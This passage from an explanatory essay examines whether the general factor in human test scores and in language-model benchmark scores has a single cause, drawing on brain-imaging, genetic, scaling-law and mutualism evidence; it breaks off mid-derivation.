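The results of a real experiment would be harder to interpret, because the researcher seldom knows what the training changed. Under sampling, about one in eight of the processes used in the arithmetic test is used in no other test, and another one in eight is used in all four. If training improved only the processes unique to arithmetic, it would produce no transfer, just as if there were a common cause. The ratio would be 1 if training improved only the processes used in all four tests.

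The mutualist ratio depends on how many abilities there are. To keep the correlations at 0.5, it has to be about 0.16 with 16 equally coupled abilities and only 0.08 with 100. A small experiment could easily miss a gain of that size. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that processing speed may be important while a child's reasoning develops, even if an adult's reasoning hardly depends on it any more. Speeding up an adult's processing would then do little for their reasoning, even though mutualism had produced the correlation between the two. Finding no transfer in adults is therefore much weaker evidence against mutualism than it appears from the table.

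### What researchers can test in people and in networks

Training is one of several ways to test what causes the correlations. Most of these methods are easier to use on neural networks than on people, because researchers can copy a network, alter it and run the experiment again.

| Kind of evidence | What it could reveal | In people | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How far a gain on one task spreads to others | Possible, though effects may take years to appear | Possible with full control of the training material, but expensive for the largest models |
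| Development over time | Whether correlations start near zero and grow, as mutualism predicts | Requires following many children for years | Requires saved copies from the training of many networks, since one network yields no correlation between models |
| Damage or removal of parts | Which abilities decline together | Mostly limited to strokes, injuries and surgery | Researchers can switch off chosen parts and restore them |
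| Genes or internal circuits | Whether the same small causes affect several abilities | Large genetic samples, in which single genes have weak effects | Researchers with access can inspect every weight, though its function may be obscure |
| Unusual populations | Whether abilities still go together when one is missing or exceptional | People with specific learning difficulties, exceptional talents or little schooling | Developers can leave a subject out of the training material |

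A gene could affect all four tests even if they have no common cause, because under mutualism a gene that raises one capacity also raises the others a little. But the accounts predict different patterns. In the four-test example, a gene acting on a common property would affect all the tests equally. Under mutualism, a gene acting on one capacity would affect one test strongly and each of the others about a quarter as much. A gene acting on one sampled process would affect about half the tests and not the rest. Researchers would have to measure the gene's effect on each test to distinguish these patterns, because its effect on a total IQ score would hide the difference.

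Damage can separate a cause from a mere correlate, but its effects in people are hard to interpret. *Cognition disconnected* notes that studies of brain injury often link supposedly distinct abilities to overlapping regions, and suggests that a general ability involved in many tasks may explain this. The sampling account also predicts such overlap. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* describes earlier studies that linked lower test scores to damage in several places, including the left frontal pole and the tracts connecting more distant regions. It criticises one of these studies for using tests that many psychologists do not regard as measures of fluid intelligence, and for ignoring the diffuse damage that head injuries cause.

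Some injuries impair one ability and spare others that normally correlate with it. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck considered this a problem for sampling, because they thought it predicted broader impairments. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that mutualism is consistent with such injuries, because abilities that helped each other grow need not depend on each other afterwards. That is reasonable, but it makes mutualism harder to refute, since broad impairments would fit mutualism too if the abilities still helped each other.

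Researchers can run cleaner experiments on a network. They can train two copies that differ only in whether the training data includes mathematics, then compare their scores on history, or they can switch off a component and see which benchmark scores fall. Comparing training data leaves some ambiguity, because a round of training may change weights throughout the network, including those used for unrelated tasks. Switching off chosen components tests more directly whether two abilities rely on the same parts of the network.

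### Several causes at once

Van der Maas and colleagues think a full explanation may have to combine a common cause, sampling and mutualism. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* proposes a model in which abilities help one another, tests draw on several abilities at once, and a few abilities, such as working memory, have an especially wide influence.

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues wrote that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. The later model allows working memory to correlate almost perfectly with *g* because working memory is central to the network. A nearly perfect correlation would therefore no longer be strong evidence against mutualism, so testing it depends more on experiments.

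Causes that operate together can also reinforce one another. Suppose that a property of the brain makes the four capacities correlate at 0.2, and that each ability then helps the others with a coupling of 0.1. The couplings alone would make the abilities correlate at about 0.27. Together, the two causes produce a correlation of 0.5, slightly more than the sum, because mutual help amplifies the advantage of people whose capacities are all high. Raising only the capacity behind arithmetic would give a transfer ratio of about 0.13, roughly half what mutualism would give if it produced the whole correlation by itself. An experimenter who found that ratio would have good reason to think that abilities help one another or share processes, but could not rule out a common cause.

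## A common biological cause in people

On the common-cause account, some property of the brain differs from person to person and raises or lowers all of a person's mental abilities together. The property must be fairly stable, because people tend to keep their rank on mental tests for life. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and at about 80. The property must also affect tests roughly in proportion to their loadings on *g*.

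The hardest requirement is that the effect be large enough. If a property correlates with *g* at *r* and affects tests only through *g*, it explains *r*² of the variance in *g* and the same share of the covariance between any two tests. With *r* = 0.28, that is about 8%. In the invented table where all four tests correlate at 0.5, comparing only people with the same amount of this property would lower the correlations from 0.5 to 0.48. To explain half of the covariance, the property would have to correlate with *g* at 0.71.

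Researchers have proposed several candidates, each of which makes its own prediction.

| Candidate | How it could affect every ability | What researchers would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | More nerve cells allow faster or more complex processing | Brain volume strongly predicts *g* |
| White-matter quality | Better fibres carry signals between regions more reliably | Fibre quality throughout the brain predicts *g*, even among people with equally large brains |
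| Fronto-parietal network | Every demanding task uses certain regions towards the front and upper back of the brain | These regions predict *g* clearly better than others do |
| Processing speed | Each mental step takes less time | Speed on very simple tasks strongly predicts *g* |
| Neural plasticity | Connections between nerve cells adapt more readily to experience | A direct measure of plasticity predicts how fast people learn unrelated things |

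### Brain size and wiring

The best single data set on brain size comes from UK Biobank, a health study that recruited half a million British adults. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a correlation of 0.276 (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.300) between total brain volume and *g*, after adjustment for age and sex. The estimate draws on 18,426 middle-aged and older people who had a brain scan and took at least one of four tests. Brain volume therefore explains less than 8% of the variance in *g*.

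Earlier estimates varied more. The first study to use MRI scans found a correlation of 0.51 in men, but it included only 20 of them. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, gave 0.33 in 2005, 0.24 in 2015 and 0.31 in 2017. The 2017 analysis covered only healthy adults and estimated that the best tests would show a correlation of about 0.40.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, examined how much such choices matter. They collected results from 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and analysed them in 432 reasonable ways, varying the samples included and the statistical method. The estimated correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Correlations in healthy people had also shrunk over the years, a common sign that early studies exaggerated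 an effect. A correlation of about 0.25 therefore seems right, though the UK Biobank data don't independently confirm this result because the meta-analysis includes them.

One of their findings fits a common cause well. In healthy people, brain volume correlated more strongly with scores on measures of *g* that the researchers rated as excellent (0.31) than with scores on those they rated as good (0.19). But the excellent measures generally combined more tests, which reduces random error and would by itself raise the correlation.

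White matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions, is a weaker candidate. Researchers can estimate its quality from brain scans that measure how water diffuses along the fibres. In UK Biobank, the two standard measures correlated with *g* at only 0.09 and −0.07 (for the second, lower values are better), and neither significantly improved predictions of *g* based on brain volume and visible damage. These measures are indirect, so they may miss differences in wiring that affect *g*.

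The UK Biobank researchers report that all their whole-brain measures together explain 6.2% of the variance in *g*. That figure is too low because it is the sum of the squared weights of the five measures, which is correct only if the measures are uncorrelated, and people with more grey matter also tend to have more white matter. Allowing for the overlap, by a calculation that is not in the paper, gives about 9%. The same correction narrows the gap between the younger and older halves of the sample, from 5.4% and 13.6% to roughly 9% and 14%. If brain structure does predict *g* better in old age, part of what it predicts may be how well people have aged, which can't explain why abilities correlate in schoolchildren.

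The best-known theory about particular regions is the Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory, which attributes differences in intelligence to a network linking frontal and parietal areas with parts of the temporal and occipital lobes. It began as a review of brain-imaging studies, but no more than 60% of them supported any single region. Data from UK Biobank support the theory only in part. Several frontal areas were among the best predictors of *g*, with correlations of about 0.17 to 0.22, but the correlations for parietal areas were only 0.07 to 0.10. The researchers may have counted some parietal tissue as part of a neighbouring area. The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain that was not central to the theory, had the highest correlation, at about 0.25. The volume of every cortical region correlated positively with *g*, which looks more like a weak advantage spread across the brain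 than the effect of one network.

### From twins to a genetic *g*

A common cause could exist even if scanners can't detect it, so researchers have also looked for it in the genes. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins have more similar test scores than fraternal twins do, genetic differences probably contribute to differences in scores. Heritability is the share of the variance in scores that genetic differences account for. Deary and colleagues put the heritability of intelligence at about 50% across all ages, with estimates as low as 20 to 30% in children and 70% or more in adults.

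Twins can also reveal whether the same genetic differences affect two abilities. Researchers compare one twin's vocabulary with the other twin's arithmetic. If this correlation is higher in identical twins, some genetic influences on vocabulary probably affect arithmetic too. The genetic correlation, *r*g, is the correlation between the total genetic influence on one trait and the total genetic influence on the other. Its contribution to the observed correlation depends on both heritabilities:

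genetic contribution = √(heritability 1 × heritability 2) × *r*g

If two tests each have a heritability of 0.5 and their genetic correlation is 0.6, genes contribute 0.30 to the correlation between them. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) describes genetic correlations above 0.60 as typical and gives 0.30 as the average observed correlation between tests, so it concludes that genes largely drive the positive manifold. If the average observed correlation is instead 0.45 to 0.50, as Ilić and Gignac give, genes would account for about two thirds of it.

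Newer studies measure DNA directly. A genome-wide association study tests millions of places where people's DNA differs and estimates how strongly each variant is associated with a trait. If the variants associated with higher vocabulary scores also tend to be associated with higher arithmetic scores, the two tests have a positive genetic correlation. Genomic structural equation modelling factor-analyses a table of these correlations, just as Spearman's successors did with test scores. The result is a genetic *g*, on which each test has a loading. The method needs only the published results for each variant, so the scores for different tests can come from different groups of people.

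Procopio and colleagues applied it to 12 tests. Seven, mostly non-verbal, came from UK Biobank, and the other five, which tested reading and language, came from studies of children and young adults. Genetic *g* explained 46.8% of the genetic variance on average, and the loadings ranged from 0.26 for reaction time to 0.92 for a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Deary and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the seven UK Biobank tests alone, in which genetic *g* explained 58.4%.

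These are shares of the genetic variance, which is a modest part of the total variance. The variants in the study by Procopio and colleagues accounted for only 16% of the variance in the average test, and the average genetic correlation was 0.45. By the formula above, these variants would contribute about 0.07 to a typical correlation between tests. Twin studies suggest a larger genetic contribution, but researchers haven't yet traced most of it to particular variants.

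After Procopio and colleagues removed genetic *g*, the average genetic correlation between tests fell from 0.45 to −0.07. This drop is weak evidence for a single cause, because the method fits the factor that best explains the correlations, which leaves an average near zero.

### One genetic factor or three?

A single factor doesn't describe the genetic correlations well. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (Wootton, Shadrin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12 tests from UK Biobank. All the genetic correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.49, but a one-factor model scored only 0.71 on an index of fit whose usual minimum is 0.95. A three-factor model scored 0.96. Wootton and colleagues interpreted the three factors as visuospatial processing, verbal and analytic reasoning, and reaction speed. Procopio and colleagues also acknowledge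 that their one-factor model fitted poorly. They used it to measure what the tests have in common, and they expected a better model to have verbal and non-verbal factors below *g*.

The three factors are still compatible with a genetic *g* above them. They correlate at 0.65 (visuospatial and verbal), 0.37 (visuospatial and speed) and 0.29 (verbal and speed). A higher factor with loadings of 0.91 on visuospatial, 0.71 on verbal and 0.41 on speed would reproduce these numbers exactly. However, a higher factor can reproduce nearly any three positive correlations, so the fit doesn't confirm that one exists. The three-factor result does rule out a model in which the tests share one genetic influence and nothing else, but few *g* theorists would defend that model.

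The result is stronger evidence against processing speed as the common cause. If *g* came from how fast the nervous system performs simple operations, reaction time should be one of the best measures of genetic *g*. In the study by Procopio and colleagues, it was the worst, with *g* accounting for only 7% of its genetic variance. Unreliable measurement does not easily explain this, because random error lowers a test's heritability but generally not its genetic correlations. But Deary and colleagues describe the association between intelligence and simple measures of speed as robust, so speed may be one contributor among several.

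### Many small genetic influences

Even a genetic *g* that fits the data well wouldn't show that the genes act on one property of the brain. In *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*, Grotzinger, de la Fuente and colleagues (2022) used DNA data to predict how active each gene is in different parts of the brain, and tested whether that activity was related to genetic *g*. They also checked whether each gene's effects on the seven UK Biobank tests were proportional to the tests' loadings on *g*. This is close to the test-by-test comparison that could distinguish a common cause from other explanations.

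The effects of 76 genes were consistent with acting through *g*, and the effects of 62 others were not. Four of those 62 lie close together on chromosome 17 and affect reaction time much more than performance on the other tests. But a consistent pattern doesn't prove that a gene acts through *g*, because small departures from the expected pattern are hard to detect.

Each association with *g* explained about 0.13% of its genetic variance. Even if all 76 genes had separate effects, which they don't, together they would explain only about 10%. Thousands of variants could still affect a single property of the brain, just as they affect height. It is equally possible that different variants slightly improve different abilities, such as memory or attention, and that many tests rely on each ability. Both possibilities would produce much the same table of genetic correlations.

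The main hint about plasticity also comes from genetic work. Grotzinger and colleagues cite a study which found that genetic variants associated with staying longer in education were concentrated in genes involved in synaptic plasticity, the ability of connections between nerve cells to strengthen or weaken. The study also implicated genes for other basic nerve-cell functions, such as releasing chemical signals. It didn't measure whether some people's brains are more plastic than others', or whether people with more plastic brains learn everything faster. Plasticity is therefore the least tested of the five candidates.

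A genetic variant that alters how nerve cells grow before birth could slightly affect many brain regions that later do different jobs. The abilities that depend on those regions would then have a common origin in development, but no single property of the adult brain would produce them all.

### Genes that act through school and family

Some genetic effects on cognitive abilities work through the environment. A variant that makes a child more willing to sit still could lead to more years of education, which may improve several abilities. Deary and colleagues think that intelligence probably leads people to get more education and that education has a smaller effect on intelligence.

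Parents' genes can affect a child who doesn't inherit them. For example, parents with variants that favour education may earn more and read more to their children. A child inherits a random half of each parent's variants, so researchers can remove this influence by comparing the variants the child inherited with those the child could have inherited but didn't. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates of variants' effects made this way with those from ordinary genetic studies. For educational attainment, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.69, and the correlation was below 1 for 27 of the 30 traits examined. The studies of genetic *g* described above used ordinary estimates, so some of the sharing they found may come from family circumstances.

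### When partners resemble each other

Genetic correlations can also arise between traits that share no biology. Suppose that different genes affect verbal and spatial ability, and that verbally able people tend to have children with spatially able people. Their children will often inherit both sets of favourable variants. The variants for the two abilities will then occur together across the population, and geneticists will find a positive genetic correlation. They call this pairing of parents cross-trait assortative mating.

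*The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* reports that, across 2,936 families, women with higher IQs tended to have taller husbands (a correlation of 0.18) and men with higher IQs tended to have taller wives (0.11). Such pairings could link genes for height with genes for intelligence even if no gene affected both.

Assortative mating seems to inflate estimates of genetic correlation for many pairs of traits. In *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022) found that the correlation between one trait in a person and another in their partner explained 74% of the variance in published genetic correlations for the same pairs of traits. This alone doesn't establish the direction of cause, because traits with a shared biology would also correlate between partners who had chosen each other for only one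 of them. But Tan and colleagues' family data also indicate that assortative mating had exaggerated the genetic overlap between 22 pairs of traits.

A more direct check uses the fact that chromosomes are inherited independently. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* explains that under random mating, the number of relevant variants on a person's odd-numbered chromosomes doesn't predict the number on the even-numbered ones. If one number does predict the other, assortative mating is a likely reason.

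Assortative mating can help create a general factor. *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* reports that different mental disorders in two partners correlated almost as strongly (median 0.13) as the same disorder in both (0.14). Their children may therefore inherit risks for several disorders at once, which could contribute to the "p-factor", the counterpart of *g* for mental disorders.

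Matching between partners probably inflates genetic *g* without accounting for all of it. Partners do seem to match on related traits. *Phenotypic covariance across the entire spectrum of relatedness for 86 billion pairs* reports a correlation of about 0.4 between their levels of education. Suppose that two abilities share no genes and have heritabilities of 0.5, and that partners' scores correlate at 0.3, both on the same ability and across the two. By a standard calculation, the genetic correlation between the abilities would be about 0.07 after one generation and would level off near 0.2 after many. That is less than half of the average genetic correlations of 0.45 to 0.49 in the two 12-test studies.

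### Common causes outside the genes

A common cause need not be genetic. Good schools teach reading, arithmetic and reasoning, and malnutrition or a serious illness in childhood could hold back several abilities together. If some children have better schooling, food and health than others, different abilities will correlate across the group even if the children's genes are identical.

Twin studies suggest that such influences could be large. Intelligence has low heritability in childhood, so most of the differences between young children come from their environments and from measurement error. In adults, illness is easier to observe directly. The UK Biobank scans show small areas of damaged white matter, which become more common with age. People with more of this damage scored lower on *g* (a correlation of −0.11). This correlation remained after the researchers took brain volume into account.

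Average intelligence test scores also rose across generations in the mid-twentieth century, much too quickly for genetic change to explain it. Deary and colleagues call the cause of this rise, known as the Flynn effect, mysterious. The rise shows that the environment can change test scores a great deal, but raising everyone's scores equally would not make abilities correlate among people of the same age.

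### The reply of *g* theorists

Deary and colleagues, leading researchers on *g*, concede that its cause is still a mystery and that "mechanistic accounts are lacking", but they think it reflects something important. The *g* factors from different sets of varied tests rank people in much the same order, and Procopio and colleagues cite a study in which these factors correlated at 0.99. Of everything a set of tests measures, *g* also tends to have the strongest links with brain structure, genes, and later success in education and work.

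These findings make it hard to dismiss *g* as an accident of which tests psychologists use, but they don't require it to have a single cause. A sum of many separate influences could also be stable, predict success at school and come out the same from different test batteries, because scores on each battery would depend on most of the same influences.

Another reply is that the common cause is the general condition of the brain, which depends on size, wiring, genes and health. The UK Biobank researchers suggest something similar when they describe brain volume as a proxy for several aspects of brain integrity. This idea fits the evidence better than any single candidate and explains why so many brain measures have weak positive correlations with *g*, but it is harder to test. If the aspects vary independently and each matters for a different mix of tasks, the theory is a version of the sampling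 account.

There is therefore good evidence that people differ in biological and environmental influences that affect many abilities at once, but poor evidence that one property of the brain produces most of *g*. The best candidate that researchers have measured explains about 8% of the variance in *g*. Plasticity or some other property that scanners can't measure might explain far more, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

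## Model size, data and spending as a common cause in AI

The obvious counterpart in AI to a brain-wide property is scale, meaning the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. Scale is easier to study than anything in the brain because developers choose it and often publish it. In the two largest studies, model size explains about 30% and 47% of the variance in the general factor, compared with less than 8% for brain volume in people.

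A common cause can make scores rise and fall together only if it differs from one model to another. Krakauer suggests that benchmark scores may correlate because language models share a mechanism, such as the transformer (the network design that nearly all of them use), or because they learn from much the same text. A feature that is identical in every model can only help explain why something that does vary, such as size, affects many tests at once.

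### Parameters, data and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network, mostly the weights on its connections. Developers count training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, and for a transformer's pretraining it is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁴ operations.

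Scaling laws describe how these quantities affect a model's error in predicting text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

*L* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *e*

Here *L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The constant *e* is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants by training models of different sizes. The first two terms shrink more and more slowly as *N* and *D* grow. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the first term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. Adding parameters does not reduce the second term, so a developer who keeps enlarging the model without adding data soon reduces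 the error very little.

The same weights have to predict every kind of text, which is probably why scale improves so many abilities. A small network can reduce its error most by learning patterns that occur everywhere, such as grammar. A larger one has room for rarer patterns, such as the dates of battles or the steps of long division, and more text provides more examples of each. But the scaling law describes only the average error, which can fall even if predictions of some kinds of text don't improve.

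### How much of the general factor is size?

Ilić and Gignac had parameter counts for 577 of their models, after excluding two very large ones. Parameter count correlated with the general factor at 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59), so it explained 29% of the variance. General ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and climbed slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Half the models had fewer than 7.3 billion parameters and only ten had more than 80 billion, so the study provides little evidence about the largest models. Ilić and Gignac tested no other predictor because they lacked information on training data and methods for enough models. If larger models had more training text or more skilled developers, some of the correlation comes from those advantages.

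Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve predicting a model's score from its parameter count, and measured how far each model scored above or below the curve. The average correlation between tasks in these differences was 0.48.

This looks like a small drop, but it implies that size accounts for about half of what the tasks have in common. Suppose that size explains a share *s* of the variance in every task. Removing its effect reduces both the shared variance and the total variance by *s*, so

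(0.64 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) = 0.48

and *s* is about 0.31, roughly half of 0.64. This calculation is not in Kearns's thesis, and it treats the tasks as interchangeable and rank correlations as ordinary ones. But it agrees well with a figure that is in the thesis: parameter count explained 47% of the variance in the largest factor.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusory proxy for size, but the results don't support this. The correlation of 0.48 that remains after the adjustment is about as high as the usual correlation between human tests. Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes parameter count, replaces the dominant factor with three smaller ones that explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But a version without parameter count produced nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Both versions rescaled the scores to allow for S-shaped progress, so the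 rescaling probably broke up the dominant factor. Kearns also acknowledges that none of these statistical models can establish causes.

### Families that differ mainly in size

The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of models that one developer built in the same way at several sizes. Ilić and Gignac describe such a test of Google's PaLM 2, in which researchers varied the number of parameters from 3.86 billion to 16.1 billion and measured performance on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not linearly on every benchmark.

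Ruan and colleagues compared 77 models from 21 families. All were base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and other skills. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family for which the researchers could estimate compute, the first component followed a simple rule:

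general score = θ × log(compute) + ν

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the general score by about the same amount. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The rule held even for specialised families such as StarCoder, trained mainly on code, and BLOOM, trained on multilingual text.

The rule explained more than 90% of the variance within each family. A single family provides limited evidence, since developers typically release only three to five sizes. With three models, two unrelated quantities would fit a straight line this well about one time in five. Finding the pattern in family after family is much stronger evidence. Ruan and colleagues also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

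A larger follow-up supports the idea that compute raises abilities together. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models on six benchmarks. Three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. Compute therefore predicts how good a model is overall but not which areas it is strongest in, as we would expect of a common cause.

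### Networks that learn at different speeds

Properties other than size could also have this effect. In 2002, the psychologist Dennis Garlick proposed that people differ in neural plasticity, or how readily the brain's connections adapt. He used artificial neural networks to show how such a difference could produce a general factor.

The abilities need not have anything in common except learning speed. A simple example, which is not Garlick's, is a population of networks that each learn four unrelated tasks, using separate connections for each task. Some networks halve their errors with every hour of practice, and others need two hours. After two hours on each task, the fast learners make a quarter of their original errors and the slow ones make half. Scores on the four tasks will therefore correlate across the population, although practice on one task does not improve performance on another.

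The correlation also depends on when the networks take the tests. After 20 hours on each task, the slow learners make about a thousandth of their original errors and the fast ones about a millionth. Both groups would get full marks on an ordinary test, and the general factor would disappear even though the networks learned at different speeds.

Scale could similarly raise all of a language model's scores without any one skill helping another, so evidence that size is a common cause is not evidence of transfer between skills.

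### Why size does not put models in order

Size predicts ability best among models that one developer built in the same way. It predicts ability much less reliably across developers and years, because methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model could match one from two years earlier with a thirty-sixth of the compute.

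For example, Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 scored about 0.6 units higher on their capability scale, which is as much as the best models typically gain in a year.

Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, can improve a model without making it larger. Developers may, for instance, train the model on examples of requests with good answers or use reinforcement learning. The gains vary by task. Zhang and colleagues found that base models, which have only been pretrained, score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them in competition mathematics and following instructions.

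Zhang and colleagues also estimated the score that only the top 2% of 13-billion-parameter models would exceed at the start and end of the period they studied.

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Models of the same size thus improved greatly at mathematics but much less on a test of knowledge. These gains can't all be attributed to post-training, because the comparison fixes the number of parameters but not the amount of pretraining text. A recent small model may have learned from far more text than an older one of the same size.

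Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures that larger models keep a clear advantage in knowledge, while small ones are close to the limit in mathematics. Part of the contrast is a ceiling effect, since larger models have little room to do better when a small one scores 94%. On a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the advantage of size among the latest models was greater in mathematics (a coefficient of 0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47).

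### One ability or one budget?

If later training improves some abilities more than others, the general factor may depend on what developers pay for. Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but models still improve at many tasks because customers want many abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

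Benchmark scores would correlate whether or not training in one field improved a model's performance in others. If it did not, a company with more money could still buy more training problems in mathematics, programming and law, so its models would beat those of a poorer company in all three. The common cause would be the company's budget, which lies outside the network. If the company stopped paying for law problems, its models would stop improving at law, however much it spent on mathematics.

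AI abilities have seemed separate at some times and linked at others. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, yet outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks.

The analyst at Epoch AI considers the Claude models' unusual profile weak evidence for the contingent world. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries. If training in one field greatly improved the others, much of this spending would seem unnecessary. But he accepts that developers might be buying such data even if what models learn from it carries over to many other fields. A company may also find it cheaper to train directly for a valuable task than to wait for general progress.

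In the base models that Ruan and colleagues studied, one component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. These models hadn't yet had most of the task-specific training that developers pay for separately, so the result is evidence against the idea that abilities correlate only because developers choose to pay for each one. A developer who builds a larger model from the same text doesn't pay separately for history and arithmetic. Developers do choose the text, though, and can include more code or mathematics if they want those abilities.

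Pretraining therefore looks more like the deep world, and post-training more like the contingent one. But even pretraining may not depend on a single deep ability. Epoch AI's two worlds leave out the possibility that compute improves thousands of separate skills at once, as learning speed did in the imaginary networks. The developer would then pay only once to improve all of them, even though no single ability inside the model was responsible for the gains.

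### An unusual test

Epoch AI suggests deciding between its two worlds by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has seen the questions in training, and checking whether the scores follow general capability. In the deep world, the generally better models should do better on this benchmark too, but in a purely contingent world there is no reason to expect this for a skill that nobody has paid to improve.

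Outsiders can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. The choice of benchmarks may also be biased, because benchmarks that the best models do badly on tend to attract attention. The image puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models may be unusual for them, but some of the models may have reasoned well and misread the pictures.

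Leaked questions are easier to check for. Zhang and colleagues used 90 models to test whether those released after the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, did better on its problems than their scores on an older mathematics benchmark predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is reassuring about leaks, but competition mathematics is still familiar to models that developers train heavily on it.

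Even with a clean and unusual benchmark, researchers would need to choose models carefully. In a mixed sample, larger and newer models would probably do better on almost any test, whether compute improves one deep ability or thousands of separate ones. A more informative comparison would use models that share the same pretraining but differ in their later training. If extra training in mathematics also raised scores on the unusual benchmark, neither model size nor the pretraining text could explain the gain.

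## Mutualism: abilities that help one another develop

On the mutualist account, abilities that start out unrelated come to correlate because each helps the others grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary can put the rules of a puzzle into words, and a child who reasons well can work out what a new word means from context. Biologists have not found a single property of the brain that produces most of *g*, and if the mutualist account is right, there may not be one.

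Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Suppose ecologists found that water quality and the variety of plants and animals all correlated across many lakes. They would not need to assume that a single hidden factor caused the correlations, because they know that species can support one another. Van der Maas and colleagues took their mathematics from ecology, where similar equations describe populations that affect one another's growth.

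### The growth equation

In their model, each ability *i* grows according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, and d*x*ᵢ/d*t* is its growth rate. The pace of growth depends on *a*ᵢ. *K*ᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help, which van der Maas and colleagues attribute mainly to biological constraints such as the size of the neural system it relies on. *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*, and the sum covers all the other abilities.

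The term before the plus sign describes growth without help, which follows an S-shaped curve. While an ability is far below its limit, the bracket is close to 1 and growth speeds up as the ability increases. As the ability approaches its limit, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The term after the plus sign adds the help from other abilities. It increases with the levels of both the helping ability, *x*ⱼ, and the ability being helped, *x*ᵢ, so an ability that has hardly begun to develop can't yet make much use of the others.

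People differ in their limits, growth rates and starting levels, but the couplings in *M* are the same for everyone. In the main simulation the limits are independent, so a person's limit for vocabulary doesn't predict their limit for reasoning.

### Why independent limits produce correlated abilities

Rearranging the equation shows where growth stops:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = (*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) × (*K*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)

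Once an ability has begun to grow, the first bracket is positive, so growth stops only when the second is zero:

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Each ability settles at its own limit plus the help it receives. For all the abilities together this is *x* = *K* + *Mx*, or (*I* − *M*)*x* = *K*, which gives the solution used earlier, *x* = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹*K*. The solution doesn't contain the paces or starting levels, so they affect how a child develops but not the adult result.

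With only vocabulary and reasoning, and the same coupling *c* in both directions, the solution is

vocabulary = (*K*ᵥ + *cK*ᵣ)/(1 − *c*²)
reasoning = (*K*ᵣ + *cK*ᵥ)/(1 − *c*²)

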